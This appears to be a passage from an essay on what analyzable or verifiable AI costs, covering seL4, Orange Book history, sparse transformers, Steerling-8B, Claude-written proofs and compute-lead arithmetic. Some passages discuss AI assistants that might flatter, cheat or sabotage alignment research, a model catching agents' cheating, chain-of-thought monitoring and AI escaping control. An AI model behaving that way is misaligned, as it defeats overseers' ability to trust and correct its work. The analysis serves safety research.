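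Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers, set out to build an A1 system for its VAX computers. Its security kernel would run ordinary operating systems in separate virtual machines, so that a program in one could not reach secrets in another. The company conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but did not begin full field tests with outside users until late 1989. The tests went well, and Digital's engineers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they had never finished its detailed formal specification. Digital canceled the project in 1990.

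Steven Lipner, the manager responsible for Digital's VAX kernel, concluded that too few customers would buy it, though some colleagues disagreed. By then the VAX model it ran on was slower and more expensive than newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for many people sharing one large machine, while much of the market had moved to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost. US export rules would have made the system hard to sell even to close NATO allies.

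Other companies had similar trouble. Honeywell, the first to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 of its systems and never broke even on the original version. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with the class below, so Honeywell gave up the formal work. Government agencies often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement when they bought. Low sales raised the price of each system and long evaluations left the systems out of date, and both reduced sales further.

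Lipner (2015) writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that officials had expected companies to start with C2, a fairly undemanding class that relied on users to decide who could see their files, and to move up as demand grew. Companies completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them for new versions of the same product, with 32 at C2 and only four at A1. By the late 1980s the government itself had turned to promoting C2, with the slogan "C2 by '92".

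Attacks on commercial software became much more visible in the late 1990s, which could have brought high-assurance systems back. But as people published more flaws, it became clear that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Governments eventually turned to narrow tests of particular security features. In 2014 the American evaluation body said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

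Most of the evaluated products were in the lower classes, so their failures are weak evidence of how an A1 system would have done. Those failures still damaged the reputation of evaluation in general. Something similar could happen in AI if developers or regulators approved weak schemes based on superficial analysis. After an accident, people might decide that analysis was useless without ever having tried the demanding kind.

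### The seL4 microkernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so if it fails, nothing protects the rest of the machine. A microkernel contains only the code that has to run there and leaves services such as file storage to ordinary programs. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers in Australia built a microkernel called seL4 and completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) describes it as the first complete operating-system kernel with such a proof. The US Defense Department had given up requiring this kind of proof in 1983.

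The seL4 team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. It estimated that a similar kernel would ordinarily take 4 person-years, so seL4 took more than five times as much work. Nearly half of the proof effort went into general tools and libraries that others could reuse. The team thought that reusing them would let it build and verify another such kernel in 8 person-years, twice the ordinary effort.

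Changes to the kernel could also require a lot of work. After adding one feature that made up less than 5 percent of the code, the team spent about a person-year repairing the proof, because the feature broke assumptions the proof relied on elsewhere. The proof scripts ran to about 200,000 lines in 2009. They now contain nearly a million lines of proof steps, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

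People who run seL4 give up almost no speed for its proof. On one processor, seL4 took 224 cycles to pass a message from one program to another, while a comparable kernel with hand-tuned code took 206. In 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4's message code, but the team kept speed as a design rule. As Heiser and colleagues put it, "security is no excuse for poor performance." By 2020 they reported that seL4 passed messages faster than any other operating system.

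The researchers released seL4's code freely in 2014. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a program in which engineers rebuilt the software of existing vehicles around seL4. One was a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional hackers with full access to the part of the helicopter's software that handled a camera could crash that part but could not interfere with the flight. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* also lists a system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots. The foundation exists to promote seL4, so the list is better evidence of where companies use it than of how widely they use it.

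In September 2024 the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of the ONVO L60, a car that uses an operating system built on seL4. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes how two or three engineers started building the system in 2021. The team grew to about 40 because seL4 is a microkernel and lacks most of what a car needs. They had to write services for files, networking and devices, and had trouble finding developers who knew this kind of system. The operating system controls functions of the vehicle's body, and NIO hopes to extend it to other functions. The company uses different software for the driver's display.

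### Why one design spread and the other didn't

Both kernels could isolate ordinary software, so that ability cannot explain the difference. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements and ran only on one company's hardware, and its customers had to give up networking and speed in return for assurance. A manufacturer that chose seL4 got a small, fast component for free and could run it on several kinds of modern processor, but still had to hire people who could build on it.

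The buyers also differed. A company that makes helicopters or cars suffers directly if its software fails, and it needs the strongest guarantees for only a few functions. Industry has generally applied formal verification to fairly small, critical programs like these, especially in transport and defense. Most servers, phones and office computers still run unverified kernels, because their owners want many features and can usually repair the damage after a breach.

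Later adoption is therefore possible, but slow and partial. Fifteen years passed between seL4's proof and the first ONVO L60, and more than fifty between the 1972 panel's report and that car. Nobody revived Digital's product, but engineers eventually adopted the idea of a component small enough to analyze completely, in a form that suited later computers.

An AI's alignment is harder to put into a small component. seL4 can contain a program without understanding it, because it only has to check whether the program may use a given piece of memory or send a given message. A guard that judges whether an AI's plan is harmful has to understand the plan, which is why Bengio thinks it must be at least as smart as the AI it watches. Developers could usefully limit which computers an AI can reach with something like seL4, but they would still need another way to judge whether to follow the AI's advice.

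### What researchers learn from a scheme that costs too much

A scheme that never becomes a product can still show which obstacles are real. In the late 1970s, researchers at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of the Unix operating system. After five person-years they had finished 90 percent of the specification but only 20 percent of the proofs, and the simplifications they made for the proofs had made the kernel about ten times slower. An observer could reasonably have concluded that a verifiable kernel must be slow.

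seL4 showed that this was wrong. With better tools, a team could verify a kernel and keep it fast. The labor was a more lasting obstacle. The UCLA team had found that most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. About thirty years later, the seL4 team found the same. In the largest stage of its proof, invariants took about 80 percent of the work.

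An alignment scheme that takes too much computation to use at the frontier could still help researchers separate the obstacles to using it. Suppose they built a small system with a convincing safety argument, but it took 50 times as much computation as an ordinary one. They could measure which steps used the extra computation, then replace one step at a time with something that used less and see which replacements broke the safety argument. If one step used most of the extra computation, others would know what to work on. With only an argument on paper, they would know that the scheme took a lot of computation but have little idea why.

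Small systems that people understand are also useful for checking other methods. If researchers already know how a network produces its answers, as they hope to with weight-sparse models, they can test whether an interpretability tool finds the same mechanism. On a frontier model, they would have no known mechanism to compare the tool's output with.

Some of what people learn from a design is useful even if they never adopt it. Before the seL4 team began verifying the C code in earnest, people had found 16 defects by using the kernel and adapting it to another processor. The team found 144 more during the proof. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. These results are a warning against relying on testing alone. More than twenty years after Digital canceled its kernel, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko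 (2012) returned to it in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* for lessons on access control, keeping a system small, and verification.

Research on an unused scheme can also go badly wrong, because no user complains when it solves the wrong problem. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book drew much of the security research community into "blind alleys". Its higher classes required systems to enforce strict rules, modeled on military secrecy, about who could pass information to whom, and commercial customers did not want them. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried the model on military email, the system was almost unusable. Engineers could make such systems practical by exempting some trusted programs from the rules, but this undermined the proofs.

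Alignment researchers could make a similar mistake by perfecting guarantees about a property that turns out not to matter. They would be more likely to notice if they tried the scheme early, even on a small scale, on work that people want done.

Knowledge also spreads to people who did not help produce it. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that alignment insights also make AI more capable. If he is right, the most general discoveries would also be the most useful to careless developers. A finding about why one particular scheme is so uncompetitive is safer to publish than an explanation of how networks reason, but it is less informative.

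### An AI that only does alignment research

An aligned system might be useful long before anyone can sell it. In the comments on Shlegeris's essay about understandable AI, one reader argued that such a system only has to be much better than people at alignment research, not competitive with unaligned AI, because people could then hand it the rest of the problem. The commenter added that the remaining problem might be so hard that even a superhuman researcher would not solve it before someone deployed a more capable unaligned system.

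Another commenter was not reassured, because a rival could build an unaligned AI to do capabilities research. That AI would be racing the careful developer's system and might well have the easier job. It would only have to reduce a model's prediction error for a given amount of computation, without dealing with anything as complicated as human values.

The first commenter replied that people may be lost anyway if an equally advanced unaligned AI arrives first. If the aligned AI arrives early enough, it could improve itself enough to protect people effectively from unaligned AI. This reply helps, but it also shows how much the argument depends on the aligned AI having a lead. In Kokotajlo's terms, the aligned system can give up some performance and cost much more to run, but it must still be date-competitive.

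Leike's division of the alignment tax leads to the same conclusion. An AI research assistant used inside a laboratory doesn't compete for customers, so lost performance matters less. How much loss the laboratory can tolerate depends on how much work the assistant has to do. Delay still matters, because capabilities continue to improve in the meantime. Leike wrote that if alignment research couldn't keep up, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be a very difficult coordination problem.

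For example, suppose a laboratory has 12 months before a rival deploys something dangerous. An analyzable assistant that triples the staff's output from the first day gives the laboratory 36 months' worth of research. A stronger assistant that multiplies output by ten but takes ten months to arrive gives it only 30, with 10 from the first ten months and 20 from the last two. The laboratory should therefore prefer the weaker assistant. If the analyzable assistant arrived that late, it would add little.

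The philosopher Carlsmith has developed the argument furthest. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he expects it to be much easier. People already assume capabilities research will work this way, with AIs building their own successors. Carlsmith also expects AI able to escape human control could do research at this level, so someone will probably have a capable enough system before control is lost. The difficulty would be getting it to do the work safely.

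The modest target also weakens Shlegeris's worry about limiting AI to concepts that people can understand, because the best human alignment researchers work within the same limit. An assistant that reasoned as they do, but faster and in thousands of copies, would still be very useful.

Carlsmith is most concerned about whether people could judge the assistant's work. In some kinds of research, they only have to check whether a number goes up. Other alignment research resembles ordinary science, where researchers can run experiments, and people have a good record of judging that kind of work. But some of it is conceptual, such as deciding whether an argument about a future superintelligence is sound. People can often check such work only by thinking about it, and human experts disagree about which existing work is any good. Capabilities researchers face some of the same problems, which may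 slow them down too, but they can measure more of their work numerically.

When people cannot judge a piece of research directly, they can consider how it was produced. They often trust a colleague's argument partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. They have much less evidence that an AI is trying to get it right, since it might flatter them, cheat, or sabotage the research. An analyzable scheme would help most here, because a good argument that the training procedure cannot produce a system that works against its developers would give people a reason to trust conceptual work they could not fully check. They might get more from an assistant trained this way than from a more capable one whose conclusions they had to doubt.

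The assistant could still fail for ordinary reasons. Alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. A laboratory might also give the assistant too little computing power or time. Carlsmith considers these failures extremely serious, and his only answer is to do the work and make the time for it.

### What automated alignment researchers could do in 2026

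Part of the argument is no longer hypothetical. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in smaller models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

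Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then scored the method by the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 36 percent on another would score 48 percent, while one that closed 90 percent on the first and nothing on the other would score zero. This kept the agents from concentrating on whichever benchmark was easiest. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

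For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

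The comparison favors the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result mainly as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

The experiment is encouraging for the limited-use argument. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.8, so a system need not be at the frontier to do useful alignment research. But the agents succeeded at work that could be scored numerically, and capabilities researchers could use much the same loop to make a model more powerful. This supports the commenter's expectation that the rival's AI would have the easier job.

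Chen and colleagues deliberately left out work that is hard to supervise, including eliciting a model's latent knowledge, a problem Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. They chose failures with good benchmarks partly because an automated researcher can be dangerous where human judges might miss its errors. In their experiment, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' code to catch cheating. On problems without a benchmark, people would be relying on one unanalyzed model to check another.

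A laboratory has little need for an analyzable assistant on work that benchmarks can measure, since ordinary models already do it well. It would want one for conceptual work, where trust matters most and the assistant would have to match the best human experts. Nobody has yet used an analyzable scheme to build a system that comes close to those experts, or even to Opus 4.8.

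## How much capability, compute and labor analyzability costs

Both sides of this dispute have mostly guessed at what developers give up for analyzability. Yudkowsky based his figure of at least 50 percent more time on comparisons with rockets and software, and ARC's 100 percent is a conjecture about estimators that nobody has yet built for trained networks. Since late 2025, several groups have made part of an AI system easier to analyze and reported what they gave up. Their figures range from about 4 percent of a model's size to 1,000 times its computation, mainly because the groups tried to make very different things analyzable.

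### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and most units play a part in many unrelated tasks. Tracing a single answer therefore soon involves thousands of connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) instead describes training networks with more units but only a few dozen connections per unit.

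Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a small transformer similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

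To test whether these models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, a program removed as much of the network as it could, by freezing units at their average values, while the rest still performed well. The units left were the circuit for that task.

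Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on dense models that predicted Python code about equally well, and the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the model had no good substitute for it.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type.

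The circuit for brackets let the researchers predict mistakes before they saw them. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list sits inside another. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Stray opening brackets in a comment led it to use too many. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. People who insist on analysis want to be able to predict failures from the mechanism in this way, though this example is tiny.

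Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and to run than dense models of comparable ability. Leike suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it, and on that scale sparse models have an alignment tax of at least 9,900 percent.

The researchers also spent roughly a day analyzing each of three circuits by hand, and they chose circuits that looked simple. At that rate, analyzing a model with a million such circuits would take one person about 4,000 years.

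### Why sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier

Much of the extra computation comes from how AI chips work. They are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. In a sparse model, the nonzero numbers are scattered among zeros. The chip can either process whole blocks, mostly multiplying by zero, or pick out the nonzero numbers individually, without using its fastest circuits.

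Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Training a sparse model also takes as much compute as training a dense one, because the procedure has to calculate an update for every weight, including those that are zero, to decide which weights to keep.

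The researchers think sparse models could be made considerably more efficient. Many units in their models stop responding during training and contribute nothing, and better software could skip some of the calculations involving zeros. But even with a tenfold reduction, sparse models would need 10 to 100 times as much compute as dense ones.

More computation may not be enough to make capable models interpretable. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes it easier to understand but less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

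Circuits for complicated behavior would also be enormous, and the researchers acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that no simple description can capture. This resembles Shlegeris's worry about concepts people cannot understand. If the worry is right, a more efficient way to train sparse models would let developers reach the limit of those models' capability sooner but would not raise it.

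### Using sparse models to study dense ones

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They hope to learn about dense models from sparse ones by connecting the two with "bridges", which translate the activity at one point in a dense model into the corresponding activity in a sparse model, and back. They train the sparse model and its bridges together, so that a calculation can start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same result.

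In one experiment, researchers connected a four-layer sparse model to a four-layer dense one. They found the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they carried this change across a bridge between the models, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end with a colon.

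If bridges worked on large models, developers could keep the efficiency of a dense model and train a sparse one only for study. They could reduce the compute needed further by training the sparse model on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception. This might well expose a mechanism that developers would otherwise miss. But the sparse model would reflect the examples of deception that people had thought to include, and an argument made in advance also has to cover examples they hadn't thought of.

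Later work has made the sparse models look more understandable without making them much more efficient. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) tests individual weights instead of whole circuits. A language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters, and the researchers check the account on new data. In two sparse models, 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 5 to 9 percent of the weights in two dense models.

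Automating the explanations could remove much of the labor. But at least 65 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short explanation that held up, and a developer who wants to rule out hidden misbehavior would need to know what those weights do.

Researchers also disagree about whether the circuits show how the models work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a critique on LessWrong with the warning in its title that such circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful". An unfaithful circuit performs the task and makes sense to people, but the full model does the task differently. Gao and colleagues had already partly conceded this, acknowledging that the circuits do not fully pass a stricter test in which researchers replace a supposedly irrelevant unit's value with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just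 its average.

Researchers have also begun to split the weights of trained dense models directly into sparse pieces, which avoids training a second network. This may reduce the compute needed to inspect existing models, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train sparse ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists the heavy computation of sparse training and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems.

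### Models built around named concepts

A developer can spend far less by leaving most of the network alone and making only its last step readable. The January 2026 survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* reports that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the loss can be small. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

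Guide Labs first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a labeling program to mark where they occur in over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. In Steerling-8B, a transformer processes the text and passes the result to an added concept module, which rewrites it as a sum of 32 concepts from the library, 128 more that the model learned without human labels, and a remainder. Since the last step only adds these up, people can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the choice of a word. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

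The concept module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters at the 10-million scale, but about 4 percent of Steerling-8B. The share falls because doubling a network's width doubles the size of the module but quadruples the size of each transformer layer. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the share would be below 1 percent in a frontier model. Christiano's strict test requires the overhead to fall towards zero in this way.

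But the calculation assumes the library stays the same size. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a more capable model may well need them. At 8 billion parameters, a module with a million labeled concepts would be roughly as large as the rest of the model unless engineers found a way to compress it. The parameter count also leaves out the work of building the library and labeling the text.

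The overhead also depends a good deal on the design. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares four small interpretable models with an ordinary model of 4.2 million parameters that shares their backbone. The smallest has 17 percent more parameters than the ordinary model, the one modeled on Steerling has 44 percent more, and the largest has more than twice as many.

A small module could still make a model much weaker. To check this, Madsen and colleagues trained small models of two types, each with and without the module, using amounts of computation that differed by up to about a thousandfold. They report that the module changed the models' rate of improvement by a small, fixed amount, and that the penalty did not grow with scale. The models with the module even seemed to improve faster, which the researchers attribute partly to the smallest ones starting out poorly because their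 library was too large for them. From the small models, the researchers predicted that Steerling-8B's error on new text would be 2.61, but it was slightly worse, at 2.72.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3, with an average of 57.8. The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6 percent on a partly different set of six tests, while five comparable models averaged 45.4.

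The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, which could explain some or all of the difference. None of them was an 8-billion-parameter Steerling without the concept module, so the scores don't isolate the module's effect on performance. The comparison among small models is better evidence of that effect, but those models are much less capable.

The concept module's drawbacks are modest, but it explains only the last step. The transformer that selects the concepts remains as hard to understand as any other. If the transformer selected a concept to deceive someone, the module would show the concept but not why it was selected. In the instruction-following version, about 89 percent of the contribution to each word passes through the module, but that figure includes concepts without human labels.

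Developers can also gain partial legibility without giving up much by using a smaller model that reasons longer in writing, which is easier to monitor than a larger model that reasons less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the resulting small loss of capability and extra computation the "monitorability tax".

### Proofs about ordinary software

Costs have fallen most in formal verification, where the main expense used to be expert labor. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years proving that 8,700 lines of code met their specification. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company.

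The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. This testing cannot cover every input. Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical statements and wrote the proofs. For example, it proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

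RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, says the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so people did not have to review each line. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version. One bug in image-decoding software appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing had missed some of the bugs for years.

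Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proof, about 900 times as many as the seL4 team had in 2009. This ratio doesn't measure the relative value of the work, because machine-written proofs can be long and repetitive, and the seL4 team proved that its code meets a detailed specification, a much stronger guarantee than not crashing. It does show that Claude worked on a scale no team of human experts could have attempted.

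Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that language models suit this work despite their mistakes because a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects wrong ones. The model then tries again, so errors waste computation but do not produce false guarantees. This arrangement could also reduce the labor of maintaining proofs, which was heavy for seL4, because a model can rewrite a proof whenever the code changes.

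The guarantees apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and run alone in a simplified mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The programs must carry out one sequence of instructions at a time and include all the library code they need. A proof for inputs up to a certain size doesn't cover larger ones, and a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers or leak a password.

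### Why safe conduct is harder to specify

People can state many software properties briefly and exactly. *log who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, quotes a theorem that a file-compression program can compress and then decompress any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and return the original. The theorem is four lines long and specifies exactly what the two functions must do together. Memory errors are similar, because the processor's rules determine whether a program stays within the memory it may use.

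Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even for software, someone has to write the specification before an AI can prove anything, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

An AI's conduct is much harder to describe. Suppose a developer wants to prove that an AI agent will never help anyone commit fraud. An email that asks an accountant to pay a supplier through a new bank account may be routine or criminal, depending on who owns the account and what the sender knows. The specification would have to define fraud, and no definition is as widely accepted as the processor's rule about memory. The proof would also need a model of banks, companies and people's intentions.

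A software library is also easier to prove things about than a trained network, because engineers write it in parts with known purposes and a proof can follow those parts. A trained network has no such design, which is one reason ARC gave up on proofs about large networks. Claude's success with software is therefore weak evidence about the cost of proving that an AI is aligned.

Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. This evidence doesn't show whether the model is safe, because a dangerous reply would get an equally valid proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that in a test on a model with 400 billion parameters, each graphics chip had about 72 times as much work to do as in ordinary use, and about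 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The method would let an outside evaluator confirm that a company was serving the model it had submitted for testing, which matters for enforcing a standard.

### The reported costs

| What people can analyze | Compared with | Scale | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small circuits for simple Python tasks | Dense models of similar ability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation to train and run, plus about a researcher-day per circuit | Gao and colleagues |
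| Concepts behind each word in Steerling-8B | Total size of the model | 8 billion parameters | About 4 percent of parameters | Madsen and colleagues |
| The same, on standard tests | Six open models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation | 8 billion parameters | Average score of 51.6 against 57.8 | Madsen and colleagues |
| The same, after training to follow instructions | Five open models | 8 billion parameters | Average score of 33.6 against 45.4 | Madsen and colleagues |
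| Whether the seL4 kernel meets its full specification | An ordinary kernel of similar size | 8,700 lines of code | About 22 person-years instead of 4 | seL4 team |
| Whether library code can crash on inputs of limited size | Proofs by human experts | 123 libraries | Claude's computation in place of years of expert work | Anthropic |
| Which model wrote a reply | Ordinary use of the same model | 400 billion parameters | About 72 times the work per chip | Help Net Security |

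Nobody has a complete alignment scheme for frontier models, so none of these figures measures the cost of one. Adding them together would not give an estimate either, because each comes from a method that yields a different kind of knowledge, and none of the methods yields an argument that a frontier model will not work against its developers.

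## How large a cost a leading developer can bear

A developer ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead for safety. Christiano has suggested that if the leaders of a field are willing to invest in safety, the field could survive a loss of competitiveness roughly in line with their lead, though he added that the real situation is messier. Applying this idea requires measuring the cost and the lead in the same units, but researchers mostly report costs as extra computation and leads in months.

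### Turning extra computation into lost time

Suppose a scheme needs *k* times as much computation as an ordinary system to reach the same capability, and the computation available to developers grows *g*-fold every year. A developer that uses the scheme and has the same chips as its rivals can match their current capability once its supply is *k* times larger, which takes ln *k* / ln *g* years.

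The research group Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 10 percent overhead would set a developer back about five weeks. ARC's conjectured alignment tax of 100 percent would double the computing power needed, a delay of about nine months. The 100- to 1,000-fold overhead of weight-sparse models would mean a delay of five to seven and a half years.

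A developer with a constant twofold overhead stays nine months behind where it would have been, but it doesn't fall further behind each year. If the overhead grew along with the models, the delay would grow too. If the overhead shrank towards zero, as Christiano wants, the developer would gradually catch up.

The answer depends heavily on *g*. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 is for worldwide sales of new chips, though the total stock has grown at nearly the same rate. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold over one year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center, which matters most for very large training runs, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year.

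ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, based on how AI capabilities have risen with computation in the past. IFP concluded that the top US laboratories, with roughly 16 times as much computation as the Chinese ones, should be about 13 months ahead, whereas the formula with *g* = 2.5 would give three years.

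| Extra computation | New chips (2.5-fold a year) | Largest data center (3.3-fold) | Capacity to run agents (4.6-fold) | IFP's rate (16-fold in 13 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2-fold | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 100-fold | 5 years | 3.9 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 years | 5.8 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |

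Better algorithms probably explain part of the difference between IFP's rate and the others, because they let developers get more out of the same chips. If algorithms doubled what developers got from each chip every year, the effective supply would grow fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and a twofold overhead would delay a developer by about five months. But this assumes the analyzable scheme benefits as much as ordinary systems do. If engineers improve only dense networks, for example, the overhead of a sparse one grows.

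The formula also assumes equal budgets. With 16 times as much computation as their Chinese rivals, the top US laboratories could absorb a tenfold overhead and still have more left to use. With a 100-fold overhead, they would have about a sixth as much as their rivals.

Some costs don't fit the formula. More chips don't help people review a safety argument faster, so one has to add review time separately. Yudkowsky's estimate is already in units of time and needs no conversion. If a finished system takes more computation to run, the developer may have to charge more for it but won't necessarily release it later. The permanent limit on capability that worries Shlegeris can't be expressed in months.

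### How large the leads are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured by release date, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk's writer adds about two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests that the gap could reach nine months as the US restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

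Some test scores suggest a much closer race. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware quotes a different index, on which the leading American model scores 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 percent. Such percentages are a poor measure of how far behind the Chinese models are in time, because once the best models answer most of a test's questions, a large difference in ability may produce only a small difference in score.

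A nine-month American lead would just cover a twofold overhead at *g* = 2.5, while a seven-month lead would cover only about 70 percent extra computation. At IFP's rate, the same leads would cover about sevenfold and fourfold overheads. A 10 percent overhead fits comfortably within the lead at every rate in the table, but a 100-fold overhead doesn't fit at any of them.

The leading American company has a smaller lead over other American companies than over China. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models between the two scores that Tom's Hardware quotes, but the index doesn't show how many months separate them. At *g* = 2.5, a three-month lead would offset an overhead of about 26 percent, and a one-month lead about 8 percent. The overhead the leader could bear would depend on its lead over China if a law made every American company use the same scheme, and otherwise on its lead over the next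 company.

Amodei accepts this limit. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging from their policies, Qian thinks their implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. A country that follows this rule may keep building its lead without ever using any of it for safety.

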